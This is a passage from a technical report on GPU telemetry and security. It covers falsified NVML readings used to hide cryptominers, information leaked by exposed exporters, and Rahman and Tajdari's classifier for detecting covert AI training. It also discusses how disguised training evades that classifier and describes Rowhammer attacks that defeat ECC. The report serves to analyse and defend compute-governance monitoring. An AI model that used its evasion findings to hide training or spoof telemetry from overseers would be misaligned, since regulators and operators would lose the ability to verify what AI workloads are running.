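Most gaps will have harmless causes, such as a restart, an update, a network fault or an engineer's use of NVIDIA's performance tools. The response should depend on other records. If the server's general monitoring stops along with the Exporter, the server or its network has probably failed. An attack is more likely if only the Exporter stops and its network records show a burst of requests from an unfamiliar address. A rack meter would still show whether the GPUs were drawing power during the gap.

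The alert has to run on a different machine from the Exporter, because an intruder with administrator rights could turn off an alert on the same server, and a server crash would stop it too.

### What exposed readings reveal

Outsiders can use GPU telemetry even if they cannot alter it. Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* notes that Prometheus's security guidelines do not treat metrics as secret. That may be reasonable for one temperature reading on a private network, but a public Exporter also reveals the GPU's exact model, permanent identifier, utilization, memory use and error history.

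SANSAR's operators had to run nvidia-smi on the victim's system to learn which GPUs it had. Anyone who opens a public Exporter's page can see similar information. An attacker could look for expensive GPUs with low utilization, where a miner might run longer before slowing down someone else's work.

About 60 percent of the GPUs in Lava's scans reported zero utilization. Each reading covers at most a second, so this does not mean the GPUs were idle 60 percent of the time. The sample was also not typical of AI data centers. Consumer GPUs and mining farms made up 35 percent of it, and another 25 percent came from "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

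With repeated readings, Lava could follow individual GPUs by their identifiers even when a server's name or address changed. A competitor could use this to estimate how many GPUs a company was running and when a long training job began. If the operator had turned on pod labels, the names of teams and projects might be visible too.

Lava also found 12,096 public servers running Node Exporter, a program that publishes general information about a server. The data included operating systems, firmware versions, storage paths and network hardware. In some cases, the researchers could match this with GPU activity to build a detailed picture of an AI system. An attacker could then check the software versions against lists of known flaws before trying to break in.

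Customers set up most of the exposed services at cloud providers. Markovic reports that Lava found 71 public DCGM Exporters at the GPU cloud company Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had set up all of them. A provider can warn customers or block the port by default, but customers who control their own servers can usually reopen it.

### Counters and a neighbor's workload

Someone who shares a machine can learn more from the counters than an outsider who sees an average every 30 seconds. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get information about a neighbor's program from the NVLink connections between GPUs. Transfers take longer when another program is using the same link, and performance counters show patterns in the traffic.

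The timing and counter leaks complement each other. A slow transfer suggests that the link is busy, while a counter can show how much data crossed it and when. Two programs that cause similar delays may have different traffic patterns, so the counters can help an attacker tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues used the leaks to distinguish 18 scientific and deep-learning applications. Their best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, was about 98 percent. They were choosing among known applications, which is easier than identifying an unfamiliar program.

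NVIDIA had already restricted the profiling counters to administrators, because detailed activity counts can reveal what another user's program is doing. Ordinary users can usually still read utilization and memory use.

DCGM Exporter can undo part of this protection. By default, it publishes tensor-core and memory-interface activity, so anyone who can reach the page can see readings that the driver would deny to an ordinary user on the server, though the default 30-second interval hides most of the short patterns that would help identify a program. Shortening the interval to catch miners also makes the published data more useful to a spy, so restricting access to the page matters more at one-second sampling.

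### What Fleet Intelligence would catch

Fleet Intelligence is an opt-in NVIDIA service for monitoring GPUs across many servers. A program on each enrolled machine collects a description of the machine, including its network addresses, operating system, last boot time, driver version, and the GPUs' serial numbers and firmware versions. It also continually collects readings such as clock speeds, memory use, memory errors, and how long a GPU has run slowly because of heat or a power limit.

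NVIDIA describes this program as an "in-band" agent, meaning it runs inside the monitored server's operating system. It gets its readings from DCGM and related sources. If a modified NVML library gave DCGM false values, the agent would pass them on. An intruder with administrator rights could also interfere with the agent directly.

The service could still help an investigation. Readings stored before the attack would remain available for comparison, and a server that suddenly stopped reporting would stand out. An unexpected restart or driver change could be another clue, although an attacker can replace a library without changing the reported driver version.

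NVIDIA's attestation system checks the GPU itself. The GPU uses a private key in its hardware to sign measurements of its firmware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with known good values. A match is evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered the measured firmware.

That would not catch SANSAR's false readings, because the attackers changed software on the server, and a genuine GPU with its original firmware should still pass. Checks on the server's own software would be more useful. With measured boot, for example, a server records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts. If those fingerprints covered the boot image, a verifier on another machine could detect the change when a rootkit was added to it. Comparing the NVML file with NVIDIA's original could also reveal the modified library, but the comparison would have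 to run from a trusted system, because the rootkit could hide files from tools on the infected one.

Even these checks would verify the software rather than the readings. If the GPU signed each reading with its own key, a modified library could withhold the reading but could not change it without invalidating the signature. This is why tamper-resistant counters appeal to regulators. The signed message would also need to include a time or sequence number. Otherwise, an intruder could save a reading from an idle GPU and resend it while the miner was running.

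## Detecting hidden AI training from nine NVML counters

A cloud provider that rents out GPUs for inference may want to know whether a customer is using them to train a model instead. A regulator may want to check this across a whole data center, and both may be barred from seeing the customer's code or data. In a June 2026 paper, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine ordinary NVML readings, collected once a second, are enough to detect training. Their classifier was right about 98 percent of the time, but on a large fleet even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms an hour.

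### Why training looks different from inference

During inference, a model runs a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and sends the result to the next layer. Training also runs a forward pass, then compares the output with the correct answer and runs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change.

For each layer, the backward pass needs two matrix multiplications, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how the layer's own weights contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass:

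training arithmetic per token = 1 forward pass + 2 for the backward pass = 3 × inference arithmetic per token

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token for the forward pass and another 28 billion for the backward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But a monitor that reads only NVML can't measure how many tokens the GPU processed. Training on one million tokens takes about as much energy as inference on three million, so total energy alone can't distinguish the two.

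The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is not enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups on an H100, most of them inference, and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved from memory. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, this ratio fell within the range for training. Language models processing a prompt came especially close to training because they also handle many tokens at once.

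A detector therefore also has to look at how the readings change over time. Each training step loads a batch of data, runs the forward and backward passes, and updates the weights. Repeating this step thousands of times can produce a regular rhythm, such as the seven-second cycle that Sheinberg and colleagues recorded at Princeton. The timing of inference work depends more on when requests arrive and how long the answers are. Readings taken once a second can reveal a seven-second cycle, but not cycles shorter than about two seconds.

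### From nine readings to a probability

The nine readings are GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, SM clock speed, memory clock speed, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Memory utilization is the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing its memory. None of the nine is a profiling counter, and Rahman and Tajdari report that collecting them did not measurably slow the GPU.

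They divided the readings into windows, with 30 seconds as the main length, and calculated 166 features for each window:

- **Simple statistics:** 117 features give 13 statistics for each of the nine readings, such as the average, the spread and the extremes.
- **Repetition:** 15 features compare utilization, power and memory use with their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier.
- **Other patterns:** The remaining 34 include the rhythm of the power draw, the energy used so far, whether power and memory use rise together, and how soon memory use levels off after a program starts.

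A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. The trees are like the one Tanana used to find miners, but an algorithm builds each one from a random sample of the examples and considers only some of the features at each step. The forest combines the trees' answers into a probability that the GPU is training. A regulator could set a low threshold to catch more training, while a cloud provider might set a higher one to avoid falsely accusing customers.

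The features matter more in combination than one at a time. Logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, reached only 89.8 percent accuracy on the same data.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two stages. One forest detects whether the GPU is doing AI work. If it is, a second forest classifies the work as training or inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. This prevents the second forest from learning that a certain wattage on a certain GPU means training.

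### What the tests covered

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models. Six were data-center models (two versions of the A100, two of the H100, the H200 and the B200). The other three were a laptop GPU and two gaming cards.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, and language models with up to 70 billion weights |
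| Disguised training | 421 | Programs written to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | Simulations, rendering, cryptomining and idle GPUs |

The paper's counts of distinct workloads don't agree. The text lists 93 for training, 40 for inference and 19 for other work, which adds up to 152. A table lists only 16 for other work, and another passage gives a total of 162. The numbers of runs are consistent, so the discrepancy doesn't change the accuracy figures. But it leaves some doubt about how many different harmless programs were used to measure the false-positive rate, though the number was probably about 60.

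Neighboring windows from one run are nearly identical, so a classifier trained on one and tested on the next would score misleadingly well. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari divided the windows into five groups, keeping all windows from a run together. They trained the classifier on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

However, each workload ran about nine times on average, so the training data could include other runs of the same program. The main accuracy figure therefore mostly measures how well the classifier recognizes familiar programs. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari left one undisguised workload at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy fell only slightly, to 97.6 percent.

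The runs were also short. All 1,404 took about 65 hours of clock time, or less than three minutes each on average. Large training runs last for days or weeks and include pauses to save the model, progress tests, and restarts after faults. A classifier fitted only to data from the first minutes of training may not recognize these phases.

### Results for undisguised and disguised training

These are the main results, from tests that included both ordinary and disguised training:

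| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all cases that the classifier got right |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training that it flagged |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other work that it wrongly flagged |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of flagged cases that really were training |

Shortening the window to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy.

The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on each of the nine models after training it on the other eight. It scored 100 percent on every model except the B200, where it scored 99.8 percent according to the paper's table and 99.4 percent according to its text. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent when the classifier was trained on one data-center model and tested on another, but often fell below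 50 percent when it was trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-center GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari also report 100 percent accuracy on new runs of undisguised programs. That is hard to reconcile with a 3.06 percent false-positive rate, because all the inference and other harmless runs were undisguised. The perfect score may have come from a classifier that did not have to catch disguised training. A classifier that does may have to flag more borderline readings.

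Rahman and Tajdari tested the disguises over five rounds. In each round, they wrote new programs to evade the current classifier, then retrained it on those programs. They created 20 families of disguise. After training on examples from a family, the classifier detected every run from that family.

Disguises the classifier has not seen are a better test, because a real evader can invent new ones. Rahman and Tajdari left each family of disguises out of the training data in turn. Detection averaged 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier's internals. Across all 20 families, five had detection rates below 90 percent.

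Disguised training was easiest to detect when it ran on several GPUs, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 percent. The GPUs have to exchange results as they train, which leaves more patterns to hide. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic, but none of its nine readings measures NVLink. It must have relied on indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilization while the GPUs communicated. The tests used a single server with at most eight GPUs, so they do not cover training spread across many servers.

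In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and some disguises escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of that round's disguises, the classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the ones it had not seen. The 43 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from a family of disguises with only three variants.

Rahman and Tajdari compare this situation to an AI developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier, but an evader would not need to steal theirs because they have released it publicly. Anyone who uses the released version should expect results in the 43-to-87-percent range, and possibly worse until they can train on examples of a new disguise.

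Measurements from outside the GPU could catch some of what the classifier misses. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific programs, but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised programs, because the disguise also kept the CPU busy. A rack meter would measure this extra power, which NVML misses.

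### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

A 3.06 percent false-positive rate sounds low, but a large operator has to classify a huge number of windows. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and none of them is training a model. If the classifier judges each GPU every 30 seconds, it makes 120 decisions per GPU per hour:

10,000 GPUs × 120 windows = 1.2 million windows an hour

1.2 million × 3.06% = about 36,700 false alarms an hour

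This calculation assumes that the windows do not overlap and that the 3.06 percent rate applies to each window. It also assumes that the company's harmless work resembles the test programs, which is the least certain assumption. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference servers that handle many users at once, and those could be the most common harmless workload in such a fleet.

The 97.4 percent precision would not carry over either. About 62 percent of the test runs were training, so most alerts were bound to be correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 11,900 of their windows in an hour and wrongly flag about 36,400 windows from the other 9,900 GPUs, so only one alert in four would be correct.

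**Combining windows.** An operator could wait for several flagged windows in a row before sending an alert. The benefit depends on whether the errors are random or always affect the same programs. The table shows both extremes for the fleet with no training.

| Flagged windows needed in a row | False alarms an hour if errors are random | GPUs wrongly flagged if errors always affect the same ones |
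|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,720 | 306 |
| 2 | 1,124 | 306 |
| 3 | 34 | 306 |
| 4 | 1 | 306 |

If the errors are random, requiring four positive windows in a row almost eliminates false alarms, but the operator has to wait two minutes. If certain programs always look like training, 3.06 percent of the GPUs produce all the errors, and a longer wait does not remove any of them. The operator can still group the alerts by GPU and investigate 306 cases instead of 36,720.

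The real pattern is probably between these extremes, but the window tests suggest that many errors cluster by program. Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for every window from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from random noise, longer windows should have removed far more of them.

**Comparing with the declared job.** The scheduler's records can reduce the number further. Suppose 6,000 of the GPUs have approved training jobs and the other 4,000 are supposed to run inference. The operator needs alerts only for the inference GPUs, and if the errors cluster completely, about 122 of those GPUs would trigger false alarms. With eight GPUs per job, that is about 15 jobs to check.

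Many of those jobs may run the same inference software. Once an engineer confirms that a program is harmless but looks like training, the operator can add its readings to the classifier's examples. This is safer than ignoring all future alerts from the program, because someone could later use it to hide real training.

### Detailed profiling and timed puzzles

A monitor can learn more about a program by measuring it in greater detail. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware counters to check whether an AI model is as large as its operator says. This could help a customer who suspects that the provider is running a smaller, cheaper model than the one they are paying for.

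The method works because larger models need more arithmetic and load more weights from memory. WAVE collects counts for individual GPU programs, including matrix multiplications and bytes loaded, and searches for model dimensions that fit those counts. The code published with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests claimed model sizes 25 percent above or below the true size and includes data from an H100 and two gaming cards.

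Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. They put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute task would take 13 to 54 minutes. WAVE uses Nsight Compute, a tool for profiling GPU programs in detail, and is far too slow to run continuously. It may still be practical for spot checks, because the published tests of minimum model size generate only two tokens. Its accuracy can't be compared with that of the nine-counter classifier, because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference rather than between inference and training.

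WAVE and the nine-counter classifier both need accurate readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that an adversary may control the server and even the GPU's firmware. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the GPU takes to return the correct answer, rather than reading its counters. A GPU that is busy with other work should take longer.

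Three of the puzzles test the GPU's speed at different kinds of calculation, including matrix multiplication on the tensor cores. The fourth checks what is in the GPU's memory. The outside computer has the GPU store a large block of random data. Later, at an unpredictable time, it sends a fresh random number, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to produce the answer. If another program has taken over the GPU's memory and the data has moved to the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link.

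In tests with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this delay added more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. Monfared and colleagues got a similar result when they ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same GPU. The model and the stored data did not both fit in GPU memory, and the answers slowed noticeably.

The memory test uses little power because it runs only occasionally, but on an 80-gigabyte GPU it leaves about 20 gigabytes for legitimate work. The three calculation puzzles run continuously, so they draw more power and slow down the customer's programs.

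Monfared and colleagues do not give false-positive or false-negative rates, and they used language-model inference, not training, as the competing work. Their tests show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, which is useful for checking a GPU that should be idle. However, the tests cannot distinguish training a model from answering prompts.

### Looking for unusual behavior

The nine-counter classifier needs labeled examples of training. An alternative is to look for any departure from normal behavior, which doesn't require examples of what might go wrong.

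*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPU program's counter readings with trusted recordings of the same program. It added short markers to the start and end of each section to line up the two recordings. The system raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row, on the same principle as waiting for several flagged windows.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, including one that made an image-recognition model skip some of its layers. Average detection rates ranged from 95 to 100 percent, with false-positive rates of 2 to 9 percent. The highest false-positive rate for a single program was 25 percent, for a sorting program that finished too quickly to produce enough readings. They also designed a version built into the GPU, which would slow programs by an average of 4.6 percent.

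This approach could help an operator check whether a GPU is running the declared job. However, the operator would need a trusted recording of every approved program and would have to add markers to each one. That is realistic for a company that runs a few programs of its own, but not for a cloud provider whose customers bring their own code.

Chen and colleagues' system, Unveil, needs no trusted recordings because it compares each program with its own recent past. It takes more than 400 readings from each server every 100 milliseconds and summarizes them in three-second windows. It flags a window when at least two of three statistical methods classify it as unusual. Monitoring slowed programs by less than 2 percent.

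Unveil looks for faults that reduce performance, such as a GPU power limit that is set too low. After it flags a window, it compares the unusual readings with patterns from known faults. In tests with deliberate faults, 40 percent of the flagged windows matched the correct pattern, and Unveil flagged 51 percent of all windows that matched the correct pattern. In fault-free runs, none of the flagged windows matched a known fault, but the false-positive rate could still be above zero because Unveil could flag healthy windows that matched no pattern.

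Unveil might detect an inference server that switches to training partway through a job. But it uses the beginning of each run as its first reference, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a stable problem that is present from the start. Training that begins with the job and continues steadily would also look normal. Neither group tested its system on hidden training.

### Readings that the operator cannot alter

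All of Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the NVML readings being genuine. Someone hiding a training run could falsify them, as SANSAR's operators did to hide their miners.

The assumption is most reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer controls only their own programs, while the provider controls the operating system and hardware. The provider can then collect the readings itself. This doesn't hold if the customer rents a whole server with administrator rights, unless the provider has a separate, protected way to read the GPU.

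It is much harder for a regulator to monitor the company that owns the GPUs, because the company controls all the software that produces the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say three protections would be necessary:

1. **A protected source:** The monitoring program has to read the counters in a way that the company's software cannot alter.
2. **Signed messages:** The hardware has to sign the readings in a way that prevents anyone from altering or resending them.
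3. **A verified monitor:** The regulator has to confirm that the company has not replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that protected counter readings of this kind do not yet exist and that power measurements from outside the chip are only a weak substitute.

One option is to run the monitor in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep programs safe even from the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, writes that it is unclear whether the security assumptions behind these environments are acceptable for this purpose. Monfared and colleagues are more skeptical, noting that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions and that NVIDIA does not claim to protect against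 advanced physical attacks. Those attacks are relevant here because a company that owns the GPUs has unlimited physical access to them.

### Training is not the same as unauthorized training

Even with genuine readings and no errors, the classifier can only detect whether a GPU is training a model. To determine whether anyone approved the training, the operator still has to compare the result with a record of what each GPU is supposed to be doing.

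The comparison works best on GPUs that should never train models, such as those in a customer-facing inference service. It is least useful on a research cluster, where training is normal. An employee approved to train one model could train another, and the classifier would correctly report training either way. The operator would need other evidence, such as the program's files, the data it opened or the model it saved.

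The classifier also labels each GPU separately and does not estimate the model's size or the total computation. Many proposed regulations apply only to training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. To apply such a rule, a regulator would have to work out which GPUs were training the same model, for how long and at what speed. Otherwise, 1,000 researchers each training a small model on one GPU could look much like a single large run on 1,000 GPUs.

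## Memory errors as a sign of attack: the GPUThor experiments

Mining and training programs use a GPU normally, so neither should cause memory errors. Some attacks work by causing these errors, and the GPU's counters record many of them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the memory of an NVIDIA workstation card that had ECC turned on. The results give a rough idea of what such an attack would look like in telemetry and how hard it would be to distinguish from a failing card.

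### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row regularly, about 31 times a second in GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation cards. Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows many thousands of times between refreshes, and a cell in a neighboring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The attacker only needs to run a program on the GPU and doesn't have to touch the data that changes.

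Researchers have used Rowhammer against computers' main memory for over a decade. The Hacker News (2025) reported GPUHammer, the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, in July 2025. A University of Toronto team flipped bits on an RTX A6000, which could let one user tamper with another's data and make an AI model less accurate. NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC.

GPUHammer flipped about two bits in each memory bank, a block of tens of thousands of rows. Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, followed within a year, and the strongest averaged 95 flips per bank. With so few flips, two rarely landed close together, so ECC could repair them one at a time.

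### One, two or three flipped bits

NVIDIA does not publish its ECC method, but Lin and colleagues concluded from their tests that the A6000 protects every 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. The ECC's response depends on how many bits flip within the same 16 bytes.

| Flipped bits | What the GPU does | What the telemetry shows |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit and carries on | One more corrected error |
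| Two | Detects the error but cannot repair it, and stops every program on the card | An uncorrectable error, an Xid error, and a memory row marked for replacement |
| Three | Can treat the error as a single flip and change a fourth bit | One more corrected error, as if the repair had worked |

The last case is silent data corruption, in which programs continue with wrong data. The GPU reported the triple flip as a corrected error, and nobody reading the counter could tell it from a harmless repair. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that the corruption leaves no trace, which is slightly too strong because the counter did record an error.

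After an uncorrectable error, the operator has to reset an A6000 before anyone can use it again. During the reset, the GPU swaps the faulty row for a spare, a process NVIDIA calls row remapping. Each bank has eight spare rows. A ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank sets a failure flag, and the card then qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

### A day of hammering with ECC on

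GPUThor hammers memory much harder than the earlier attacks. Lin and colleagues tested it on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, spending a day on each of four banks per card. With ECC off, they flipped between about 4,500 and 23,600 bits per bank. The flips were dense enough that some fell within the same 16 bytes, in 387 pairs and two triples.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The experiments therefore provide evidence of a takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web reports that the attack took over all four cards with ECC enabled.

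The first version of the paper appeared in August 2026. It reported 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a day of hammering one bank, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The revised version covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, still with one silent corruption. That averages 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank per day, or about one an hour. The failure flag came on within 18 hours.

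An attack at this rate would be hard to overlook. Every uncorrectable error stops all work on the card, and Lin and colleagues estimate that the repeated recoveries would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. But the operator might blame the hardware. If they followed the failure flag and returned the card for replacement, they would send away a working card and leave the attacker's account active.

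A dashboard of volatile error counts might never show more than one uncorrectable error at a time, even after 11 in a day, because each one forces this card to reset, which clears those counts. The aggregate count would show all 11.

Lin and colleagues found no flips when they ran the same patterns on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100 and H100, or on newer GDDR6 cards. The A100's ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, but an attacker would first have to cause them.

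### Error counts as an alarm

Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for a jump in corrected errors or in row remapping, because either can reveal an attack. They did not build a detector or measure a false-positive rate, and they point out two weaknesses.

Silent corruption does not trigger row remapping, which follows only uncorrectable errors, so an alert on remapping would have missed the triple flip. The corrected-error counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

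With ECC off, the most effective test on the A6000 flipped about 1,500 bits an hour. If ECC repaired nearly all of them and counted each one once, the counter would rise by about 12 every 30 seconds and reach roughly 3,000 in two hours. An alert for 100 corrected errors in ten minutes would go off within minutes, but one for 10,000 in a day might never go off, because the counter could stall first.

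Neither alert works unless the operator collects the data. DCGM Exporter's default configuration leaves out the ECC totals. With ECC off, the GPU neither corrects nor counts flipped bits, so the operator of a shared A5000 in that state would have no error count to watch.

Ordinary users can read the number of corrected errors with nvidia-smi, so an attacker can also use it to test whether an attack is working. Lin and colleagues also describe a slower search for vulnerable memory that takes about four days on the A6000 and avoids uncorrectable errors until the attack itself. During the search, the card would not crash and no rows would need replacing, so corrected errors would be the main warning.

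Other readings add little. In Benda and colleagues' memory-attack test, power and utilization looked like those of any memory-heavy job.

NVIDIA published new guidance on August 21, 2026. OSG (2026), which supports a shared pool of research computers, summarized it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defense. It also advises operators to turn on the server's IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. It says they should monitor corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, and review who shares each GPU. NVIDIA recommends data-center products where security matters most. OSG's summary gives no alert thresholds, so each operator has to work out what is normal.

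### How unusual are 11 uncorrectable errors in a day?

The best evidence on natural error rates comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied 11.7 million GPU-hours of its records in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). They found 34 uncorrectable memory errors on 448 A100s over two and a half years, and 24 on 608 H100s over about five months.

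Those GPUs use HBM, whereas the A6000 uses GDDR6. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match, since its data, from an earlier period on Delta, include 400 A40s with GDDR6. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recorded only two double-bit error events on the whole machine in about a year, and could not tell which GPU model either came from. The A40 figure below therefore assumes the worst case, that both came from A40s.

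| GPU | Memory | Uncorrectable errors | Average time between errors on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, normal use | HBM | 34 in 9.6 million GPU-hours | 32 years |
| H100, normal use | HBM | 24 in 2.1 million GPU-hours | 10 years |
| A40, normal use | GDDR6 | At most 2 events in about 3.4 million GPU-hours | About 200 years or more |
| A6000 under attack, first version | GDDR6 | 11 in a day | 2.2 hours |
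| A6000 under attack, revised version | GDDR6 | 94 in about four days | 1 hour |

Eleven errors in a day is about 41,000 times the H100's natural error rate, 130,000 times the A100's, and 790,000 times the worst-case rate for the A40. The A40 rate is estimated from at most two events, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The contrast is probably even greater than it appears from the HBM figures, because only 18 of the 58 uncorrectable-error cases that Cui and colleagues counted were double-bit errors, the kind that GPUThor caused. The other 40 were cases of repeated single-bit errors at one memory location, which the NVIDIA driver also treats as uncorrectable.

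If natural errors were independent of one another, a single H100 would average λ = 24 / 88,768, or about 0.00027, uncorrectable errors a day. The chance of at least 11 would then be

λ^11 / 11! ≈ 1 in 10^47

Eleven is far too small a number to take seriously, because natural errors come in bursts and a faulty card can easily exceed it. Zhu and colleagues found 39,144 double-bit errors in one day on another supercomputer, Polaris. Fewer than 12 of its 2,240 GPUs had any double-bit errors during the study, so at least one must have recorded more than 3,500 that day.

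Error rates also differ greatly between clusters. Polaris had about 2,600 times as many double-bit errors per GPU-hour as Delta, so an operator should not reuse a threshold from another cluster.

Counting separate events is safer than counting errors, because one event can add thousands to the counter. On the A6000, 11 uncorrectable errors meant 11 crashes, each followed by a reset. An operator could set an alert for a second such crash on the same card within 24 hours. An attack causing 11 crashes a day would trigger the alert after about four and a half hours on average. If errors were independent and occurred at the H100's natural rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce one false alarm every 3.7 years. Bursts of errors would make false alarms more common, but most of those alarms would point to a card that needs attention anyway.

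Corrected errors are noisier. Zhu and colleagues saw none anywhere on Delta on 71 percent of days, but a single day in August 2023 accounted for 112,656, nearly two-thirds of the study's total. A rule that flagged any day with more than 1,000 corrected errors across the cluster would have flagged about 6 days on Delta and 62 of 326 days on Perlmutter, a larger machine. The researchers found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilization, so those readings would not have explained the bursts.

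### Telling an attack from a failing card

An operator who sees a burst of errors can check where they occur, because the driver logs the location of each uncorrectable error. If one damaged row is responsible, the errors should stop once the GPU replaces that row. A hammering program will go on to cause errors in other rows, although a bank that is failing as a whole could do the same.

The timing of errors can also help distinguish an attack from a hardware fault. A hardware fault stays with the card, while Rowhammer errors should stop when the attacker's job ends and may appear on the next vulnerable card that runs it. Scheduler records can show which jobs were running each time errors appeared, but on a shared GPU the job that crashed may belong to the victim.

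How seriously to take the possibility of an attack depends on the memory type. On an A6000 that strangers share, repeated uncorrectable errors are a good reason to suspend untrusted jobs while someone investigates. The same errors on an H100 are much more likely to come from a hardware fault, because nobody has shown that GPUThor works there. Delta's operators replaced two H100s in 146 days because of uncorrectable errors and failed row remapping, with no suggestion of an attack.

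### What the Xid codes can show

The driver reports uncorrectable errors and many other faults as Xid codes. The ordinary causes in the next table come from NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, and the last column combines the A100 and H100 counts from Cui and colleagues. Experiments support the link between Rowhammer and codes 48, 63 and 64, but the links to other possible attacks are inferences from what each code means.

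| Xid | What the driver reports | Ordinary cause | Attack that could produce it | Number on Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | An exception while running a program | A program reads past the end of an array | A failed attempt to exploit a memory bug | Not counted |
| 31 | A memory page fault | A program uses an invalid address | A failed exploit, or corrupted memory | 10,600 |
| 48 | A double-bit memory error | Failing memory | Rowhammer | 18 |
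| 63 | A row marked for remapping | An uncorrectable memory error | Rowhammer | 50 |
| 64 | A failure in row remapping | No spare rows left | Prolonged Rowhammer | 8 |
| 79 | A GPU that no longer responds over PCIe | A faulty connection, GPU or driver | Someone disconnects or damages the card | 10 |
| 94 | An error confined to one program | An uncorrectable memory error | Rowhammer, if it worked on these GPUs | 27 |
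| 95 | An error that affects several programs | An uncorrectable memory error | Rowhammer, if it worked on these GPUs | 30 |

Codes 94 and 95 come only from GPUs that can try to confine an error to one program, a feature introduced with the A100. The four cards in the GPUThor experiments lack it, so operators of those cards should watch for codes 48, 63 and 64 instead.

An Xid code on its own is weak evidence of an attack. Delta's A100s and H100s together produced about 22 Xid 31 errors a day while both groups were running, so one more from an intruder's failed first attempt to exploit a program would look like another student's programming mistake. Cui and colleagues left Xid 13 out of their study because user programs usually cause it and it does not affect the GPU's health.

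Error names can also be misleading. Xid 110 is called a "security fault error", but NVIDIA says it should be uncommon unless the hardware has failed, and recommends undoing recent hardware changes and cold-booting the system.

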